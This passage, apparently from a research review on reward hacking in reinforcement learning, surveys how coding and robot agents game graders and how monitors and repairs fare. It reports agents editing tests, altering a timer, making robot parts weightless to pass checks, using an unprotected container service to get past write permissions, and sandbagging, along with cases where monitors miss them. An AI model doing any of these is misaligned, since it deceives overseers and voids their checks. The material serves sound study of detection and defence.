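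They then removed components while keeping the model, algorithm and number of rollouts the same. The table shows accuracy on questions the model hadn't seen in training.

| Reward components | All questions | One call needed | Two calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 66.2% | 94.4% | 1.3% |
| Format, answer and execution | 63.6% | 87.3% | 12.6% |
| Format, answer and parsing | 71.3% | 95.2% | 14.7% |
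| All four | 98.6% | 99.4% | 97.9% |

Adding only the execution reward improved accuracy on questions that needed two calls but reduced it on questions that needed one. Overall accuracy fell by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance in a test of 766 questions, but the 7-point fall on single-call questions is probably too large to be chance.

To find the reason, Kulkarni and colleagues read rollout logs at intervals of 100 training steps. The model had learned to send most queries to a small set of "safe" tools that reliably ran without errors, so it collected the execution reward while giving wrong answers. They don't report what share of queries went to these tools. The final model can't have always behaved this way, since it still answered 87 per cent of the single-call questions correctly.

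They argue that the parsing reward prevents this shortcut by helping distinguish good calls from bad ones. But that reward checks only whether a call follows the tool's specification. A well-formed call to an irrelevant tool still earns 5 of the 10 points under the full reward: 1 for format, 3 for parsing and 1 for execution. The parsing reward may instead help indirectly by giving partial credit for imperfect calls to the right tool, so the model may keep trying that tool until its calls start to work.

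### Shortcuts in coding tasks

Coding agents often receive a single reward, 1 if their program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. There are no separate components to compare, so an auditor has to look at what the agents did. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, measured how often agents used three possible shortcuts while fixing faults in software projects:

- Between 4.6 and 20.5 per cent read the project's saved history, which can contain the solution.
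- Between 2.4 and 19.4 per cent edited the test files.
- About 1.9 per cent downloaded the reference solution.

The researchers measured these rates before introducing defences against the shortcuts. Du and colleagues don't explain the wide ranges or report how many agents passed because of a shortcut. Programmers also have honest reasons to read a project's history or edit its tests, so the counts may include legitimate work. Rates vary between environments, and downloading was far more common in the programming environment that Zarov and colleagues audited.

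The figures don't show whether training made the shortcuts more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines that question using coding and non-coding tasks. Every frontier model in the study exploited flaws in how the tasks were specified, and reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models did this.

Du and colleagues found that the grader itself applied the reference solution in about 2.5 per cent of the tasks they inspected, so an agent could pass without fixing anything. If every attempt at such a task passes, the task gives GRPO no training signal but still raises the average reward.

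Du and colleagues also classified agents' failures. In one training run, the agent's success rate on 500 test tasks rose from 63.8 to 68.6 per cent. Attempts that edited the wrong file fell from 6.4 to 3.0 per cent, but attempts that used up their budget by repeating the same steps rose from 1.6 to 5.4 per cent, or from 8 tasks to 27. The reward scored all these failures zero. The increase in repetition is less certain than the other figures because a program inferred it from repeated actions.

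Problems outside the policy can also cause a sudden fall in reward. In another run, average reward on test tasks dropped from 0.556 to 0.150. The records showed that only 60 of 172 rollouts had reached the grader, because the software that set up the tasks was failing.

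## How reliably can people or models spot a shortcut in a saved trace?

Researchers can test a reviewer on traces whose correct labels they already know. In published tests on language-model traces, results range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. The tests differed in the kinds of shortcut they included and in how much information reviewers had about each run.

Four collections of traces cover most of that range. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of models working on software and research tasks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 fictional coding sessions written by a model. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,632 runs in which models cheated on command-line tasks. *BenchShield*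 (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) provides labels for 456 public runs of AI agents.

| Collection | Source of the shortcuts | What the reviewer saw | Best or main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Arose without prompting | Transcript, with reasoning if available | 87% caught, 5% false alarms |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Written by a model | One session, or several together | F1 score of 45% singly, 63% together |
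| Bercovich and colleagues | Models told to cheat | Transcript with the instruction to cheat removed | 62% caught with reasoning, 44% without, at 5% false alarms |
| Zheng and colleagues | Public runs | Transcript and score, but no grader records | 35% caught, 62.5% false alarms |

### Natural and invented cases

METR looked for unusual scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and used models to classify transcripts. People then reviewed every suspected case, confirming 103 reward hacks that nobody had asked for and 1,014 benign runs. The shortcuts found are probably easier to recognise than those the search missed. METR expects about 6 per cent of the 8,229 runs labelled benign without review to be mislabelled, or about 490 runs.

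The monitors were language models that read each transcript in sections and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The best, GPT-5, had an AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. The 87 per cent figure in the table uses a threshold at which 5 per cent of benign runs raise an alarm, about as many as METR thinks it could check by hand.

Even that monitor would raise mostly false alarms where hacking is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs contained a hack, it would catch 87 but also flag 495 benign runs, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be real.

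Monitors also missed some obvious cases. One agent that had to make a program run faster changed the clock so that the grader would measure a thousandth of the true running time, and described the change in a comment. A monitor based on o4-mini gave this run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

TRACE was designed to be harder. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions and was told to make the shortcuts subtle and introduce them gradually. The sessions cover 54 kinds of shortcut, from altered tests to code that only looks well documented. The model also wrote benign sessions that take some thought to recognise as benign. Three software engineers reviewed the sessions and accepted about 81 per cent. Their agreement on whether a session contained a shortcut was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

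The best TRACE score on single sessions, 45 per cent for GPT-5.2, is an average of two F1 scores, not the share of hacks the model caught. Deshpande and colleagues compute one F1 score for hacks and another for benign sessions. The F1 score for hacks combines the share of flagged traces that really are hacks with the share of hacks that the reviewer flags. A score of 45 per cent is very poor, because TRACE has 268 hacks and 249 benign sessions, and tossing a coin on that mix would score about 50. A reviewer that never raised a false alarm but caught only 12 per cent of hacks would also score about 45 per cent.

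### Reading several traces together

GPT-5.2's score rose to 63 per cent when it saw sessions in groups. Claude Opus 4.5 improved more, by 34 percentage points in groups of ten. On single sessions, Claude had raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. The models also named the kind of hack more accurately when more of the other sessions in the group were benign.

An auditor can compare several rollouts of one task to look for shortcuts. A strange way of passing a test may look like an ordinary design choice until the auditor sees how other rollouts passed it.

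Deshpande and colleagues read 34 sessions for each model to find out why the model missed hacks. Some models failed to flag a shortcut because the user in the session had accepted it. Others failed to flag one because the agent had openly described what it was doing, or classified a fake solution as poor engineering. The models detected altered tests much more reliably than shortcuts that depended on context, such as misuse of leaked information.

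### What the model's reasoning adds

The abstract of *Terminal Wrench* reports that the AUROC of a model acting as judge fell from 0.97 to 0.92 when the agents' reasoning was removed. But the first figure comes from transcripts that still contained the instruction to cheat. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, give the results for each step:

| What the judge could read | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
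|---|---|---|
| Instruction to cheat, reasoning and actions | 0.968 | 82% |
| Reasoning and actions | 0.947 | 62% |
| Actions only | 0.917 | 44% |

Removing the reasoning therefore accounts for only part of the fall, but it still matters, because the judge misses 56 per cent of hacks without the reasoning.

Belenky and colleagues also trained a small detector that could run on a laptop. It caught 83 per cent of hacks at the same false-alarm rate when it could read the agents' reasoning. A version trained and tested without that text caught only 23 per cent. Some of this difference may have arisen because the detector learned to recognise rewritten text, as Bercovich's team had used a model to rewrite the cheating agents' messages but not the honest ones.

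METR found that hiding an agent's reasoning made sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) harder to detect but made little difference for detecting reward hacking, though few of the hacking runs had visible reasoning. METR suggests that a hack has to appear in the agent's code or commands, while a decision to do badly may appear only in its reasoning. But the hacks missed by the detector that saw only actions consisted mostly of ordinary commands for listing and reading files, which look innocent on their own.

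### What the grader's records add

Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the task description, the transcript and the final score, but withheld records of what the grader had received and how it had produced the score. The model labelled each trace three times, and 36.4 per cent of its labels were right.

The paper describes the sample as "40 reward-hacking and non-reward-hacking trajectories". The error rates fit 40 of each kind (26 hacks missed and 25 honest runs flagged), but not any split of 40 total traces.

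Zheng and colleagues conclude that the transcript alone doesn't carry enough information. But a reviewer with no information would be right about half the time, so a result this far below 50 per cent suggests that something in the transcripts misled the model, or that the model used a different definition of reward hacking from the people who labelled the runs.

Their full system also receives records from the computer that runs the test, and it can return "inconclusive". It gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs, and 121 of those verdicts (96 per cent) were right. Counting the 18 inconclusive results as errors lowers the figure to 84 per cent. These runs were different from those in the transcript test, and many were replays of known exploits or runs of the official solution. The difference between 36 and 96 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much the extra records help.

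In the labelling work, some agents tried to cheat by changing something they expected the grader to use, but the grader never used it. The labellers could tell only because they still had the reward records and the grader's output. A transcript shows what the agent tried, but often not whether it changed the score.

### The same score from a shortcut and an honest mistake

A score that exceeds real progress does not prove that the agent took a shortcut either. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which an agent must check a list of orders against delivery records. The agent's score is the share of listed orders that it has marked complete. It can raise this score by removing orders from the list or by marking orders complete without checking them.

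To separate cheating from mistakes, Kezendirane replays the agent's actions, undoes the suspected manipulation in the final state and computes the score again. The manipulation raised the score if the repaired score is lower. Three scripted runs with six orders show how this works:

| What the agent did | Score | True progress | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six orders but got three wrong | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
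| Checked three orders and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checked three orders and removed the other three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last run, the agent completed all three orders left on its list. Restoring the removed orders makes its score three out of six, or 0.5. The first run contains nothing to undo, so its score stays at 1.0. This method shows what raised the score, but not whether the agent meant to cheat or was confused.

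Kezendirane then tested monitors on 60 runs by a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B. The runs included 14 attempts to use one of the two exploits and 35 honest failures.

| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for two specific actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for any unearned rise in score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
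| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to look for any unearned rise in score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the prompt made the small monitor flag either too many traces or too few. Gemini was better at separating shortcuts from honest failures whose scores were also too high, with an AUROC of 0.80, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.66 to 0.93. The fixed rules did best partly because they check for the same two actions that define the labels.

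Giving the monitors more information didn't always help. Those in the table received the full log and a list of what each action had changed. With the first prompt, adding that list raised the small monitor's catches from 10 to 13, but also raised its false alarms from 10 to 20.

### Seeing an action without recognising the shortcut

Kezendirane also tested an exploit that no prompt or rule mentioned. An agent that has finished two of four required orders scores 0.5. If it adds two easy orders from another batch and finishes those, its score rises to four out of six, or 0.67, with no further progress on the task.

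Gemini flagged none of 25 scripted runs that used this exploit, even when told to look for any unearned rise in score. It usually described the extra orders correctly but treated the run as an unfinished task. The small monitor, using the full log and the first prompt, flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest failures. However, it gave the wrong reason every time, describing the agent as removing required orders when the agent had added others. The fixed rules caught none of the exploit runs.

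A monitor can therefore raise a correct alarm but explain it wrongly, or describe the behaviour correctly but give the wrong verdict. An auditor who trusts the small monitor's explanations would try to fix the wrong fault, and one who reads only the verdicts would miss Gemini's useful descriptions. The results are from one artificial task and one scripted version of the new exploit, so they show that these errors happen but not how common they are. Kezendirane also cites research in which monitors trained on prompted hacks often failed to recognise hacks that arose during training.

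### Finding when a shortcut began

The tests so far check whether a trace contains a shortcut. An engineer may also need to know when the policy started using it, to choose an earlier checkpoint. This is hard to test because researchers usually don't know the true starting point. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem with CHERRL, a training environment that contains a deliberate fault.

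One language model judges each answer against a rubric, which gives the clean reward. A second checks for a planted feature, such as self-praise. Training uses the combined reward:

training reward = clean reward + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see whether a rise in reward comes from better answers or from the feature. The clean judge may still have other biases, because "clean" means only that it lacks the planted one.

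Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. In separate runs on each dataset, they rewarded particular words, a friendly tone, self-praise or a fixed format. The model learned the shortcut in six of the eight runs.

The onset is the first training step at which two measurements both reach a threshold:

- The average gap between the training reward and the clean reward is at least 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. Since the feature is worth 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20 per cent of answers have it.
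- Among the highest-scoring answers, at least 15, 20, 25 or 30 per cent use the shortcut, according to a separate pattern search.

The researchers average each measurement over five steps to reduce noise. They combine the three gap thresholds with the four shares to get 12 possible onsets, then take the most common one as the reference and report the earliest and latest as a range. The reference onsets fall between steps 68 and 478. Most ranges are narrow, but the range for the run that rewarded a fixed format spans steps 301 to 443 because the habit spread slowly.

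Within each dataset, the model found a shortcut sooner if good answers tended to have the rewarded feature early in training. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and the model took more than 450 steps to adopt it.

### Bracketing the onset

The paper's detection agent sees the training step, the prompt, the rubric, the answer and the total reward. It doesn't see the clean reward or the name of the planted feature. In successful runs, it worked in five stages:

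1. It sampled answers from early, middle and late in training.
2. It looked for a habit that distinguished late answers from early ones.
3. It measured how common the habit was at several steps, to find one step before the rise and one after it.
4. It examined more steps between those two to narrow the range.
5. It reported an onset with its evidence.

In one health run, the agent noticed that late answers often ended with phrases containing "feel free". It measured how often these phrases appeared, searched closely around the rise, and reported step 91 as the onset, which matched the reference exactly.

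If the habit becomes steadily more common, the search can be quick. With 512 steps between a clean checkpoint and an affected one, halving the range nine times narrows it to a single step. But each comparison needs enough answers to estimate how common the habit is, and a habit that comes and goes could send the search in the wrong direction.

In an exploratory run without the middle stages, another model compared the first and last checkpoints. It correctly recognised the shortcut but reported the onset as step 631, the last checkpoint, whereas the reference onset was step 116.

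| Detector | Runs detected | Total error in steps | Total distance outside the reference ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 | 11 |
| General coding agent with the same model | 6 of 6 | 198 | 80 |
| General coding agent with Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 | 224 |
| Monitor that judges sampled steps separately | 3 of 6 | 217 | 172 |

The last row counts errors only for the three runs that the monitor detected. Letting the monitor see the reward as well didn't help. The difference between the first two rows suggests that the search method mattered as well as the model. Most of the best agent's 120-step error comes from the format run. The agent reported step 383 for that run, which is well within the wide reference range.

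All six runs in this test contained a shortcut, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in healthy training. Each run had only one planted fault. The agent sometimes identified when the problem began but named the wrong cause, as Kezendirane's small monitor did. With a larger Qwen model, for example, it identified when self-praise began in one run to within a step but called the shortcut a format template.

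### How well people agree

Five of the paper's authors also labelled the shortcut as absent, weak or dominant in 120 answers from four of these runs, without seeing the training step, the reward or one another's labels. Pairs of labellers agreed on 85 per cent of answers on average, and all five agreed on 85 of the 120. Only one answer received both an "absent" and a "dominant" label.

These people had practised on examples and knew which shortcut to look for. OpenAI's expert testers had no description of a shortcut to look for when they reported that GPT-4o felt slightly off. The audit therefore shows that people can consistently recognise a shortcut that has been described to them, but not how often they would discover a new one. It also measures agreement between people on text, so it can't be used to estimate their error rate on robot videos.

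### What a recording leaves out

In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that learned from people's judgements of short video clips. The hand moved between the camera and a ball, so it appeared to grasp the ball without touching it. The researchers added lines to the scene to help people judge depth. A second camera angle would also expose this trick. But cameras don't measure force, so Bora checked the contact force under the humanoid's foot.

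A text trace can end before the shortcut takes effect. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a program to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. Once the grader ran it, the program changed the grader's model of the robot, making the robot's parts almost weightless so that almost any movement would pass the physics checks. During the recorded session, the agent had only written and edited its program, so a log of its actions showed no tampering with the grader's files. The evidence was in the program and its edit history.

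The trace may also leave out the software around the task. In another case, an agent lacked permission to write to the folder that held the graded answers. It found an unprotected service that managed its container, the isolated environment it worked in, and used that service to put a file in the folder. The service did not appear in the task's files, so a reviewer who studied only those files could not have known about this route. The grader rejected the file and gave a score of 0, so an audit limited to high scores would have missed the attempt.

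Some failures don't show up in any single trace, even a complete one. METR notes that a model that deliberately underperforms may look exactly like a weaker model. To detect this, a reviewer may have to compare the model's results across many tasks and look for any that are worse than its other work would predict.

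## How should a reward be changed once a shortcut is found?

The obvious way to fix a shortcut is to add a penalty, but researchers disagree about how freely to do this. Bora holds that every joint a policy controls needs either a reward component or a commanded target. Knox and colleagues hold that a reward should measure outcomes people want for their own sake, and they see it as a warning sign when designers tune a reward until the policy looks right.

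### The argument for covering every joint

A joint can affect the return even if the reward leaves it out. Few designers would have predicted that the humanoid's waist would end up at its mechanical limit.

Joints are also easy to list. Bora's policy controls 11, so a designer can check them all in a few minutes, which nobody could do for every breakable object in an office. The rule doesn't force the designer to pick one correct pose, because a commanded target like the one Bora gave the waist also satisfies it.

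### The argument for measuring only outcomes

Keeping a robot's waist straight is useful only as a means to other goals. A penalty on twisting also discourages the twists the robot needs to catch its balance. Most reward components like this have exceptions, and each component adds a weight that somebody has to choose.

Adding components can also fail to help. Bora's attempts to fix the leg lift this way failed. The reference motion was impossible, and by his analysis the extra components only changed which possible motion the policy learned.

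*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues) cites the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, which advises designers to use reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. Sutton and Barto break this rule when they give one of their agents a bonus for exploring. A reward for only the final outcome is often hard to learn from, so designers add guidance and adjust it by trial and error. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward that way.

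### What happened when experts tuned a reward

In 2023, Booth and colleagues tested the effects of this habit in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

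The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by true score. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. One of the 107 functions written by people earned an average true score of 232,055 over a training run with one algorithm and an average of 107 with another.

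Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for this task. Of these, 53 per cent wrote a reward whose best policy was not the best policy for the task in at least one layout of the grid. Twenty-two people tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, but 15 of them had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they kept with at least one of three standard algorithms.

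The most common mistake was to rank the four states by how good they seemed and ignore how rewards add up. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible.

Staying at the water earns more reward than making trips for food when the food is far away. Suppose the food is 9 steps from the water. An agent that makes the trip eats for about 10 steps before it gets thirsty, walks back thirsty and hungry, drinks, and returns to the food hungry. It earns roughly 10 − 9 + 2.7 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while staying at the water earns 0.3 per step. If the food is only 3 steps away, the trip earns about 0.49 per step and is the better choice, so a designer who tested only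 that layout would not see the problem.

The study used a single toy task, and 29 of the 30 participants were students, so its percentages may not apply to professional robotics teams. It measured how well agents learned, not whether a repair removes a shortcut. But it gives a reason to repeat an audit after changing the algorithm or its settings, even if the reward stays the same.

### When a new component is justified

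These experiments are stronger evidence against tuning by intuition than against adding a component for a failure seen in a trace. The two positions also overlap, because many joint components measure outcomes. The football robots' knee penalty, for example, tracked a stress that broke gears. If an operator will need to point the humanoid's torso, matching the commanded waist angle is an outcome too. A penalty on changing lanes doesn't measure an outcome, since nobody would mind a lane change if the rest of the drive went well.

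Some components exist only to speed up learning. For these there is a safe form, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. The designer gives each state a number Φ, such as the distance covered along a race course, and adds this to the reward:

bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With γ = 1, the bonuses over a lap of the lagoon would cancel out, because the boat returns to where it started. Bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged, so they can't encourage a new shortcut or repair a reward whose best policy is already bad.

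A designer can also keep the same reward components and change when they count. Verma's correctness gate counts a search agent's good habits only when its answer is correct, and Luo and colleagues' re-rendered videos change when movements of the wrong object count.

### Learning a correction from comparisons

Designers may recognise bad behaviour without knowing which number to change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that learns the change from people's preferences:

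repaired reward = original proxy + g

The correction g is a neural network that takes a state, an action and the next state, and starts at zero. A person picks the better of two complete rollouts, one from the policy trained on the current reward and one from a reference policy, such as an older controller. The method adjusts g to fit these choices, assuming that a person prefers rollout A to rollout B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is A's return minus B's. It then trains a new policy and repeats the process.

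Suppose the proxy gives a boat 20 points for circling and 15 for a clean lap, but the person prefers the lap. The 5-point gap implies a probability of less than 1 per cent that the person would prefer the lap. The method could correct this by raising the lap's reward or lowering the reward for circling, and it favours lowering the reward for circling. Two extra penalties keep the correction, g, near zero on preferred rollouts and on pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly. If g subtracts 8 points from circling, the lap leads by 3 and the probability of preferring it rises to 95 per cent.

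The researchers compared repairing the proxy reward with learning a reward from scratch in four simulated tasks: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and watering tomatoes. After two rounds of corrections, the repaired rewards produced better policies than every alternative in three tasks, and matched the best alternative in traffic. Some methods that started from scratch caught up when given more comparisons, but their results often fluctuated between rounds. Another method, developed at about the same time, also learned a correction to the proxy but did worse. It didn't compare its rollouts with a reference policy, which suggests that starting from the proxy was not enough by itself.

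In these tests, a program rather than people generated the preferences, using the true reward with some random errors. It compared whole rollouts, which last 5,760 steps in the insulin task. A person might find such comparisons tiring or impossible. The correction can also use only what the state contains, so if the state doesn't record whether the vase is broken, no number of comparisons will teach g to penalise the breakage itself.

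### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues, who derived the lower bound on true improvement from a correlated proxy, don't repair the proxy at all. They assume that the true reward is some unknown function R whose correlation with the proxy is r over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They then look for the policy π that does best under the least favourable such function:

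maximise over π [ minimum over R of J(π, R) ]

J(π, R) is the average reward that policy π earns under R. Solving the inner problem turns the objective into the lower bound, which increases with the policy's gain on the proxy and decreases with χ², its distance from the reference policy.

With r = 0.8, a policy that gains 1 unit of proxy reward at χ² = 2 scores 0.2, while one that gains 1.5 units at χ² = 10 scores about −0.47. This method therefore chooses the first policy, though ordinary training would choose the second.

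In one variant, the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. The least favourable weights then show which features the policy is neglecting, and a designer can use them to revise the proxy. But they can't reveal a neglected feature that nobody listed. In the traffic task, the proxy contains average speed and the true reward contains commuting time, so weights over the proxy's features would never show that the policy neglects commuting time.

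Across five environments, including one with language models, the main version had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference policy. The variant also beat the earlier method in the environments where it was tested. The researchers didn't test it on insulin dosing or language models, where the rewards had only one feature. Both versions remained competitive on the true reward. The variant lost some of its advantage on features it hadn't seen in training.

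These results depend on r, whose correct value nobody knows in practice. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They also excluded rollouts from the worst-case figures if they reached states the reference policy never visits, although a new shortcut may well lie in those states. They reported the frequency of these rollouts separately.

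### Deciding whether to learn from an experience

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to stop a shortcut before the policy learns it. Their agent stores its experiences one step at a time and trains on them repeatedly. It also has a model that predicts rewards and a critic that estimates future return. When a new experience arrives, the agent does the following:

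1. It compares the reward it received with the predicted reward. If they are close, it stores the experience.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself. One trains for a while on the stored experiences, and the other trains on the same experiences plus the new one.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with its current reward model and critic, which stay fixed during the comparison.
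4. It stores the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. If not, it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

In one test, an agent earned reward for moving a box upwards, but a faulty cell also gave 5 points. A copy of the agent trained on those points learned to keep using the cell, which pushed the box down. The current reward model, which had learned from data without the fault, gave this behavior a low score, so the agent discarded the experience. When the researchers moved the 5 points to a place where collecting them didn't interfere with the box, the agent accepted them.

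The copies need enough training for their behaviour to differ. A version that compared the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent reward hacking, because one update hardly changes what the agent does.

Across four gridworlds and three simulated robots, the method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while the ordinary algorithms learned the shortcuts. On the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The method needs some initial data free of reward hacking. Without that data, the agent did no better than the ordinary algorithm in the box task.

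Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimates are always within ε of the true return, it will reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. That condition fails when the reward model has already learned to value the shortcut. In their example, the boat race, an agent that has learned that targets are worth points will accept circling to hit them. The method would probably also miss the turning of the humanoid's waist, which brought no unexpected reward to trigger the check. It is better suited to broken sensors and tampering, where a large reward appears unexpectedly, than to a reward component missing from the start.

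### Letting a language model rewrite the reward

Engineers can also have a language model do the trial and error. Eureka, a method that Ma and colleagues published in 2023, started this line of work. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes how Eureka works. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several reward programs. The system trains a policy on each and selects the best. The language model then reads the returns and the statistics for each reward component, and writes improved programs for the next round. On standard movement and manipulation tasks, such rewards matched or beat those written by experts.

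Component statistics can't distinguish two behaviours that produce the same numbers. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package. If the reward measures only the package's distance from the target, throwing and pushing can score equally well. The statistics also give the language model no reason to add a missing component.

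Later systems therefore added images. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2025 on the racing game Gran Turismo, in which a vision-language model filters out unsafe candidates, and Prompt-to-Policy (2026), in which such a model evaluates recorded rollouts. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to divide the instruction into subtasks and write a reward component for each. After training, GPT-5 scores each subtask from videos of the policy and explains what went wrong, then revises the subtasks and the reward code.

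In one round, the humanoid moved the package by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 noted that the hand-contact component was only 0.14 at one point in the video, and changed the code so that forward movement earned reward only in proportion to the weaker of the two hands' contacts. If one hand is firmly on the package and the other is off it, the average contact is 0.5 but the minimum is 0, so the robot earns no reward for forward movement.

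The table compares the two systems. The instruction score is GPT-4.1's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the videos match the instructions.

| Tasks | System | Success rate | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 87% | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | RDA | 90% | 0.95 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 52% | 0.47 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | RDA | 42% | 0.70 |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA followed the instructions better but succeeded less often. A separate test on two tasks suggests that the videos accounted for most of the difference. Adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 55 to 83 per cent.

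People need to check the instruction scores. RDA chooses its rewards using one OpenAI model's judgements of videos, and Lee and colleagues use another OpenAI model to evaluate the result. If both models overlook the same fault, as two robot reward models did with the wrong drawer, the score can rise while the fault remains.

### Checking the repaired reward

A repaired reward is a new proxy, and training can exploit it too. In one preference-based repair, performance eventually got worse when the researchers trained on the repaired insulin reward for longer than they had during the repair. In another, Opryshko and colleagues removed their check and trained agents on a fixed reward model. This worked in five of seven tasks, but one failure was more extreme than the insulin case: a simulated robot's predicted return rose far above anything it could achieve while its real performance collapsed.

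Old traces can't reveal such problems, because they come from a policy trained on the old reward. The engineer has to train a policy on the new reward, save fresh rollouts and audit them for every failure on the list. The repair may also have damaged the original skill. For example, Luo and colleagues' rule against moving any unnamed drawer eliminated most of the robot's successes.

The old failure should be measured independently of the reward. Suppose the warehouse adds a penalty for touching a shelf with 10 to 50 newtons while braking. The new policy might brake against shelves with 9 newtons, or against pallets. In both cases, any count of contacts that uses the penalty's definition would fall to zero. A camera that detects whether shelves and pallets have moved could still reveal the problem, as could reviewers who watch randomly chosen videos without knowing which policy produced them.

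Such a measure becomes less independent if engineers use it to choose between repairs. If they try 20 penalties and keep the one that produces the fewest shelf movements, they may select a policy that happens to damage something the camera doesn't cover. Bora makes a similar point about the test in his curriculum, which was never part of the reward but still shaped the policy because its results determined what the policy practised next. Engineers should therefore keep some routes and at least one measure out of the whole process until they have chosen a repair.
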